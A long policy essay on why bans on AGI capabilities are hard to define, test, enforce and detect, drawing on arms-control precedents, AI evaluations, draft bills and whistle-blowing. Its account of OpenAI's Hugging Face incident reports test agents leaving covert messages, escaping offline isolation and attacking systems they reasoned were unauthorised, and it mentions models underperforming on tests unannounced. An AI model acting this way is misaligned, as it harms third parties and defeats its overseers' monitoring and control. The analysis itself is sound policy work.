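Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, thinks many proposed bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, would fail as law. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernández (2025) objects to definitions such as "whatever could lead to human extinction" because a rule that uses extinction as its test would take effect only when nobody is left to enforce it.

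Hernández argues that courts can work with vague definitions because society can usually absorb their mistakes. Confusing murder with manslaughter doesn't endanger civilisation, but misjudging whether a system is AGI could. Hernández also predicts that legislators will put an AGI ban under product-safety law, as the European Union did with the prohibitions in its AI Act, and punish violations with fines. Companies would then treat the ban as they treat tax law. Multinationals can use audited books to prove that their tax avoidance is legal, and Hernández guesses that they get away with about 80 percent of it.

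Hernández would instead ban precursor capabilities, with thresholds precise enough for strict liability, under which the state doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. The essay's illustrative examples include a system copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematically deceiving people. Without such definitions, politicians will base the rules on whatever is easiest to measure, probably computing power, and company lawyers will find loopholes.

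The superintelligence bills of September 2026 partly meet this demand. They define the banned system by what it could do, so a system can qualify before it causes a catastrophe, and they add lists of precursors. But the lists include only kinds of ability, with no threshold for each.

One reader of the essay pointed out that the best-known proposals already use numbers, such as a limit on how many advanced chips anyone may own, and Hernández accepted that the original claim was too broad. A threshold can also be easy to apply and still miss the danger. Another reader described the former American ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features, but many of the features were cosmetic, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Federal law on machine guns has a similar problem. It defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of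 the trigger", and the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that this didn't cover bump stocks, which let a rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun by making the trigger reset between shots.

A lawyer in Tokyo offered the opposite model. Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines unclear, publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions, and penalises anyone who exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernández doubted that this would work in Europe and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules.

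Another proposal is to ban every system except those that are verifiably incapable, such as a model trained only on protein structures. A critic answered that a nuclear ban written this way would cover a glass of tap water. Another reader thought simple facts could exempt most harmless things, since nothing lighter than a kilogram can be a nuclear weapon. But nobody knows the equivalent of a critical mass for AGI, so regulators would have to exempt very few systems or partly guess which ones are incapable.

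### How precise limits worked in arms control

Hernández offers nuclear agreements as the model, citing their figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. These figures are less like criminal thresholds than Hernández implies. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the two weights to plan inspections, because a state that diverted that much material might be able to make a bomb. The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that seven governments set up in 1987. Its members normally refuse to export complete missiles with that capability, but it doesn't forbid anyone to build them.

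The missile regime shows how to define a capability. Its 500-kilogram payload threshold roughly matches the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, but an engineer can trade payload for range. In the 1980s, Iraq roughly doubled the 300-kilometre range of the Soviet Scud-B, partly by fitting a lighter warhead. The regime's rules therefore take this trade-off into account. They also define range as the furthest the design allows, with full tanks and the best trajectory, and disregard any operating restrictions the owner has imposed. A comparable AI law would judge a model by its best possible performance with its safeguards removed. However, nobody can calculate a model's abilities from its design, as physicists can with a missile's range.

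Countries can dispute whether a weapon crosses a limit even when the limit is an exact number. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the first kind of test for some missiles meant for ships or aircraft. The United States concluded that Russia had developed a banned weapon by combining the two sets of tests.

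Russia said the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, 4 percent below the limit. In January 2019 it put the missile's launch canister on display near Moscow, but American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could learn a missile's range by looking at it. The United States kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources. NATO governments supported the accusation, Russia never accepted it, and the United States left the treaty that August. The two governments had argued about the missile for five years, even though they agreed on the range limit and its definition.

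An earlier dispute began with a measuring error. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant earthquake recordings, using a relation of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers find by recording explosions of known size. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. If the difference was 0.35 of a magnitude and *b* was 0.8, the Nevada formula would overstate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look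 like one of about 410.

American analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about its size, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration reported several Soviet tests as likely violations. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the Soviet record consistent with the limit. That year each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, using a cable that was placed in a nearby hole and crushed by the shock wave as it spread. The treaty came into force in 1990 and gave each country the right to make such measurements at the other's test site.

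The governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations, because bomb designers can't predict yields exactly. AI developers can't predict a new model's abilities exactly either. But a ban meant to prevent a violation we couldn't recover from can't allow one or two accidents a year, so legislators would have to set the threshold well below the level they fear, which would forbid some safe systems.

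### How testers measure a model

Testers usually give a model a task and count how often it succeeds. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model averaged 16.

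A law against the capacity to hack computers has to treat those results as either legal or illegal. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that one success is enough, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

Failures are weaker evidence than successes. Suppose a model's true success rate is 5 percent. There is about a 60 percent chance that it would fail all of ten trials, and the tester might then report that it can't do the task. Someone who ran it a hundred times would almost certainly see it succeed at least once.

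The institute also estimates time horizons, which express an AI system's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. One common way of doing this assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of two hours or less. A legal limit of four hours would therefore ban this model if the law measured ability at 50 percent reliability, but not at 80 percent.

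These abilities also change quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, at 80 percent reliability, and newer models surpassed the earlier projections. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 8 and the faster one by about 34. Legislators who set a limit by extrapolating from today's models could badly misjudge what it will cover.

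Tests can understate what a model can do. A poor prompt, a missing tool or a low limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, can keep it from reaching a result that a more determined user would get. The institute gave some models up to 100 million tokens, and a tester who stopped at 10 million could have missed their later steps. Models also sometimes perform below their ability, with no mention of it in their output.

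Developers keep improving models after testers have finished with them. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the original's success rate on the same range. Other people can improve models too. One reader who answered Hernández recalled that university researchers learned to add step-by-step reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000, about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. A model that was legal at release could therefore become illegal after a stranger modified it cheaply. The first summary from Sanders and Casar covers this by including systems that someone "can easily" modify to have the banned abilities, so to comply, a developer would have to anticipate what other people might discover.

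Simulations can also overstate a model's abilities. The institute's ranges have usually lacked defenders who notice an intruder, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company.

Results also depend on which tasks the testers choose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges that the testers had labelled easy and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels don't reliably predict how well a model will do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that models' AI research abilities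 are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. To make this easier to judge, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the extra duties.

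This gives a developer clear notice, and a mistake only subjects it to unnecessary testing, paperwork and security measures. The same presumption would be harder to justify if someone could go to prison because of it. It would also miss more and more systems as algorithms improved, as any fixed limit on computation would. The definition compares each model with the current leaders, so it doesn't identify a fixed level of danger, which a ban would need.

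### Which systems would already be illegal

Reason bases its claim that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI already in use on the sponsors' own description of today's models. The sponsors may have exaggerated, but test results from late 2026 are stronger evidence for the part about hacking than their statement is.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched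 off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Those conditions matter a lot to a company that wants to know whether it is in danger, but much less to whether it would be breaking the law. The Sanders–Casar bill bans even possessing or funding a system that can hack into computers, so OpenAI would probably be in breach as soon as the bill took effect, and its investors might be too. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the public version, with safeguards on, doesn't display this ability, but that wouldn't help with the version without safeguards that the company holds.

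OpenAI wouldn't be the only company affected. Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a simulated network months earlier, and the bill's list, as Reason reports it, sets no minimum level of skill. A ban on possession could eventually also apply to universities and hobbyists who downloaded openly published models when it was legal. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that such models were six to ten months behind the leading models in cyber ability. A later comparison found a smaller gap, though the institute warned that this might not hold for the most recent advances.

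The British draft would treat the same results differently, because it punishes improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help, so it meets the draft's requirement that a model hack "independently". OpenAI could still keep it, but would risk punishment for training the next one. ControlAI's draft calls an improvement "material" if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence available at the time. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into Zero Energy, to GPT-6 Astra, which always did, would surely qualify. The change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to judge, because both succeeded every time. The institute would need a harder range to measure how much better the newer model is.

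AI research is a less clear case. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much of the company's research its agents can do alone. According to the October estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. They succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the work of writing code to run and serve models.

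The American bill lists the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A company whose model completes nearly half of certain research tasks is in breach if "automate" covers part of the process, but not if it means the process as a whole. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that humans are still central to AI development. In an earlier report, published in September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. But it also wrote that agents appear to be "meaningfully accelerating" research, which a prosecutor could cite against it.

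The same division of labour at OpenAI would probably be legal under the British draft, as long as a person approved each material stage beforehand. The draft doesn't specify how carefully that person must review each stage, so a researcher who approves fifty experiments a day from an agent's list might satisfy the wording while the agent in practice sets the direction. Hernández's warning about companies ticking boxes applies here.

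The draft also defines automated research as an objective, so the state could act before an AI could do it. OpenAI has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says the system would work under human supervision. A court would have to decide whether that supervision amounted to approval in advance, but it could do so without measuring any model's ability.

### Intent, recklessness and fair warning

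Uncertain test results are harder for a criminal court to act on than for an AI company. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that level, and strengthened its precautions. This is a sensible way to run a safety programme, and a licensing authority could do the same, but a criminal court needs proof of guilt to convict.

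Even if tests prove what a model can do, prosecutors usually have to show what the defendant knew. American gun law also bans possession of things with certain capabilities, and the same issue arose there in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police found a rifle that someone had altered so that it could fire automatically, but the owner said it had never done so while he had it. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. A developer facing twenty years for an ability that nobody had noticed would also argue that the government had to prove knowledge.

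Reason objects that the American bill's penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If they covered only intentional violations, a company could protect itself by not checking what its system can do. Covering recklessness reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it. Under ControlAI's draft, recklessness depends partly on what the developer knew, so a company that runs fewer tests has less knowledge that can be held against it. The draft's list of compulsory precautions doesn't expressly include testing the finished model. If ministers added that requirement, a company could no longer gain by skipping tests.

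Strict liability would solve the problem completely, which is the best argument for Hernández's proposal. But strict liability fits badly with long prison sentences. Under US export controls, one of the essay's own examples, officials can fine a company for exporting controlled software without a licence whether or not it meant to break the rules, but prosecutors who want a prison sentence must prove that the violation was wilful. Legislators could divide an AI ban the same way, so that an order to stop work depends only on what the system can do, while a prison sentence depends on what the people involved knew.

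A criminal law must also tell people in advance what it forbids. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague, as the Supreme Court did in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). That law increased sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The court objected that judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk and no clear standard for how much risk the law required. The American AI bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence raises both problems, since experts disagree about which abilities could lead to superintelligence and how likely they are to do so. The six characteristics listed in the bill are more definite, and a court might uphold them even if it rejected the general phrase. Courts also accept some laws that depend on matters of degree, particularly if prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted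 knowingly.

British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but the European Convention on Human Rights requires that people be able to foresee what will make them criminally liable. ControlAI's draft would let ministers publish test methods and thresholds as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement, so a company below the published threshold would have some reassurance but no guarantee. Inspectors could also test a model without letting the company watch or keep details of the test. This secrecy would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but it would also make the law less fair, because they couldn't check beforehand whether they complied.

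Britain's new offence on AI tools for generating sexual images of children avoids most of these problems because it depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. Investigators can look at the pictures used to train it, the names of its files and how its maker advertised it, without having to decide how good its images are. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly makes it an offence to create a hacking tool intending that someone use it to commit a computer crime. Security testers often need the same software as criminals, so a test based on capability alone wouldn't separate them.

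Judging a company by its purpose is workable if the company announces that it is building superintelligence, but a company that fears prosecution can stop announcing its plans. A purpose test also doesn't catch a company that trains a general model and discovers a dangerous ability afterwards.

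## Discovering a violation in time

Even if a court could classify every AI system correctly, the authorities would still have to find the illegal ones early enough to prevent harm. Governments have hidden banned weapons programmes for six to eighteen years. Several forecasters think an AI project could go from automating its own research to superintelligence in about a year, so a capability ban would need much faster detection than has been usual in arms control.

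### What exposed secret weapons programmes

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but provides for no routine inspections, and then expanded its germ weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

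Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors who visited about twice a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings. When a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty, with help from a defector. Until July 1995, Iraq also denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme, although inspectors with much greater powers had by then worked there for four years. Supplier records did much to end this denial by showing that Iraq had bought about 40 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use.

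Syria started building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001 and disguised the outside. American analysts saw the building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside it, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that September, before it had operated.

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Iran didn't yet have to declare the plant under the rules that then applied to it, because no nuclear material had arrived. But the announcement led inspectors to breaches elsewhere. They swabbed recently renovated surfaces at a workshop in Tehran and still found particles of enriched uranium. In November 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years.

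| Programme | Began | Exposed | Hidden for | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the treaty took effect | 1989 | 14 years | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in war, then inspections |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside |
| Iranian centrifuge work | 1985 | 2002–2003 | 17–18 years | An exile group, then swabs |

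People with inside knowledge did more to expose the violations in these cases than satellites or routine inspections. Slow construction also gave other governments time to act. They missed the Syrian reactor for six years but could still act against it because it took that long to build. An AI developer, however, can copy a finished model in hours, and a deleted file leaves no residue like the uranium particles found in Tehran.

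### Estimating the violations nobody finds

A list of exposed programmes can't show how many others stayed hidden. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales got around this problem for corporate fraud in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the scandal at its client Enron, its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, along with investors, journalists and regulators, examined those companies unusually closely.

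Suppose the same share of companies, *f*, commits fraud in both groups. Close scrutiny exposes a share *a* of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, and ordinary scrutiny exposes a share *d* elsewhere. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients gives

(*f* × *d*) / (*f* × *a*) = *d* / *a*

If the new auditors exposed all the fraud, *a* is 1 and the ratio, about one third, equals *d*. If they missed some, *d* is lower. The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. The economists checked this assumption against earlier accounting data. They also estimate that about 10 percent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any year.

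One third is a worrying figure for a law that has to prevent every violation. Regular inspections of AI companies might work better, since there would be only a few to inspect, whereas a securities regulator has thousands of companies to watch. But a secret project would probably be harder to detect than a listed company, which has to publish accounts.

In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the same economists studied 216 alleged frauds at large companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. In health care, where an informant can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

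### The British draft's powers

Under the draft bill from ControlAI, the Home Secretary would hold the enforcement powers and could pass them to another public authority.

| Power or duty | What triggers it | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's report | A supplier of computing power knows or suspects that someone is using it for an offence | The supplier must tell the minister |
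| Challenge inspection | Reasonable suspicion of a past, current or imminent development or automated-research offence; no suspicion is necessary for regulated suppliers and developers with monitoring duties | Inspectors enter business premises, copy records and test models |
| Preservation notice | Data or equipment may be relevant to an investigation | The holder must keep it unaltered |
| Suspension notice | The minister reasonably believes that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | The recipient must stop an activity or switch off equipment |
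| Emergency direction | A precursor skill has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security, and an order is necessary to limit the risk | The developer must stop or take other steps, even if it has broken no law |

Surprise inspections depend on having good reasons for choosing a site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as its precedent. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. No government has used this power. A British minister inspecting a British company would have fewer diplomatic worries, but would still need to know where to look.

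The draft also gives a developer with incriminating files a reason to keep inspectors out, because obstructing them carries up to two years in prison, while developing superintelligence carries up to life. This is the problem Stigler identified with badly graded penalties. The inspection power doesn't cover private homes, so police would need an ordinary warrant to search them.

Suppliers of computing power can help the minister choose. A designated supplier would have to record who receives its computing power, how much they receive and, if known, why they want it. It would also report regularly on its total capacity and largest customers. These records could expose a customer whose purchases don't fit its stated purpose, as happened with growth medium in Iraq. But they would show how much computing someone bought, not what ability it produced. A company that trains on its own chips may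 also count as a supplier, since the definition includes anyone who controls computing power, but it would be reporting on itself.

Suspension notices and emergency directions shorten the time between discovery and action, because the minister can issue them without a trial. Such powers would be new in Britain. Whittaker writes in *Preparing for AI emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. An emergency direction lasts up to six months, and the minister must explain any renewal to Parliament. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension notice. The penalty for defying either is again at most two years, so these orders would work best on a company that wants to stay within the law.

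### Employees and companies that report themselves

The British draft extends liability to participants, so anyone who reports an illegal AI project from inside may also be admitting to a crime. To address this, the draft promises immunity to people who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It would also set up anonymous channels to a law enforcement authority and make retaliation a crime.

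The bill's wording leaves two gaps, which Parliament could easily correct. The immunity applies to offences "under this Part", while the offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in other Parts of the bill. The new crimes would take effect three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to write the whistle-blowing rules.

The draft doesn't offer informants money. Scher suggests copying the SEC's programme, which pays whistle-blowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. If a British court fined an AI company £4 billion, the same percentages would give the informant between £400 million and £1.2 billion. That might outweigh even a large shareholding in the company. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistle-blowers and their families, which matters more when the government runs the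 project.

Existing whistle-blower laws would protect AI workers unevenly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary protections cover reports of broken laws, but the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

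A capability ban would fill that gap, because employees could report the system itself as a crime, but it wouldn't make retaliation easier to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees notice.

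Congress was still considering special protection for AI whistle-blowers in August 2026. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January, already provides some, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found a dangerous result in other work might have to rely on general employment law. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including those in AI, who report crimes or dangers to health and safety.

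Companies could also report themselves. Under the British draft, a company that reported an accident would receive leniency only if it had taken prescribed precautions. A person who informed on someone else's offence could also receive reduced liability, but only if they came forward before becoming the subject of a related investigation. Competition authorities use a similar offer to break up price-fixing cartels, since each member worries that another will confess first. The offer would work less well inside a small, committed AI team whose members all expect to benefit from staying silent. Self-reporting also requires the company's leaders to understand what has happened, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows how they can fail to understand it.

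### How OpenAI missed its own agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames the break-in mainly on a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public models have. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they left one another messages in Artifactory, a system that stores software packages, and used it to reach the internet.

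The first message appeared on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security problem didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on duty traced the alarm to agents using the message board but decided not to stop the evaluation.

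In early July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week using its own AI-assisted monitoring. The company told law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. Its investigators used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first had refused to process the attack data, so they used an openly published model on their own computers.

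OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, after the agents had also attacked its internal systems. It connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. If the first unauthorised message counts as the violation, the harm to Hugging Face began 60 days later, and OpenAI started its decisive investigation after 68 days. That was eight days too late to prevent the harm, even if responding had taken no time. If OpenAI had acted on the June alarm, it would have had two weeks to respond before the harm began.

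Regulators would probably have done no better by watching public products. The model mainly responsible was internal, and outsiders could see its behaviour only when it attacked one of them. The British draft would let a minister halt such a system, but it doesn't give developers a general duty to report incidents. Visible evidence can also come too late in other fields. Journalists exposed the Chinese scientist He Jiankui's work on gene-edited babies only after the first two were born.

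OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed major training runs and further restricted its test environments. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports further breaches, including of government websites. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Florida was seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

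### Finding a project that hides its computers

OpenAI's location was known, but governments would have to look for a secret project through spies, intercepted communications, financial records, satellites and electricity use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on members' own intelligence services for this, with whistle-blowers as an additional source.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a hidden site must be before outsiders can find it. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a study in which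 software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Records help investigators trace chips that satellites can't see. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites too small to detect with these public methods.

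A determined state might hide a data centre on the seabed or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible and might be impossible to detect while running. Surveillance of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would be more likely to catch it during construction or maintenance. An underground site would be easier to maintain, according to the same study, and its builders could pass the work off as mining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply without the public grid.

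Suppliers' records might still reveal such a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so investigators could also examine the records of companies that sell those. According to the paper, inspections and satellite images would probably have difficulty detecting sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden and have strong security.

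The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. That is much higher than the share with known owners today, partly because the plan assumes both governments would open manufacturers' and customers' records. The remainder could still be substantial. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it.

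Training could finish before a search did. 10,000 hidden H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about 16 weeks at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume for their treaty. Research on better algorithms needs far less computing power. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for around half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Authorities could instead test new models for improvements that lawful research doesn't explain, but they would need access to the models, and test results are uncertain.

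### Fewer people who could report

Scher expects whistle-blowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of exposing secret projects. Automation weakens both, because a project that replaces researchers with AI has fewer employees who might object, defect or talk carelessly. A secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can do most of the research, after which it needs only chips and a capable model.

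Suppose each person who understands an illegal project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one reports within a year is 87 percent with 200 such people (1 − 0.99^200), 18 percent with 20, and 5 percent with five. Even with 200 people, the chance of a report within the first month is only about 15 percent. The real reporting rate could be much higher, because people who fear that superintelligence would kill them have a strong reason to speak. It could also be lower, because a secret project would select loyal staff.

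AI agents might not replace the missing witnesses. In OpenAI's records, agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then continued. One agent held off running unauthorised code until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But automated research can leave better evidence than conversations between people. OpenAI reconstructed much of the incident from its agents' recorded reasoning, actions and messages. A preservation notice could protect such logs at a known company, but a secret project could delete them.

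### How long investigators would have

Published forecasts of the length of the intervention window differ enormously. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides possible transitions from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). In MIRI's view, there is no time to intervene once a superintelligence exists.

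*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), has AI automating programming in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence about a year later. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, says on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he still considers a transition of a year or two possible. By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and powerful systems need access to the physical world. If they are right, investigators have far longer to discover a violation. But slow adoption by ordinary businesses wouldn't necessarily delay a hostile system that can already hack networks.

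These forecasts measure different things. Investigators have the whole transition to discover a violation only if the law bans the starting ability, such as automated research, and the system stays controllable until the end. If the system could escape halfway through, they have half as long. A ban only on finished superintelligence gives them none of that time.

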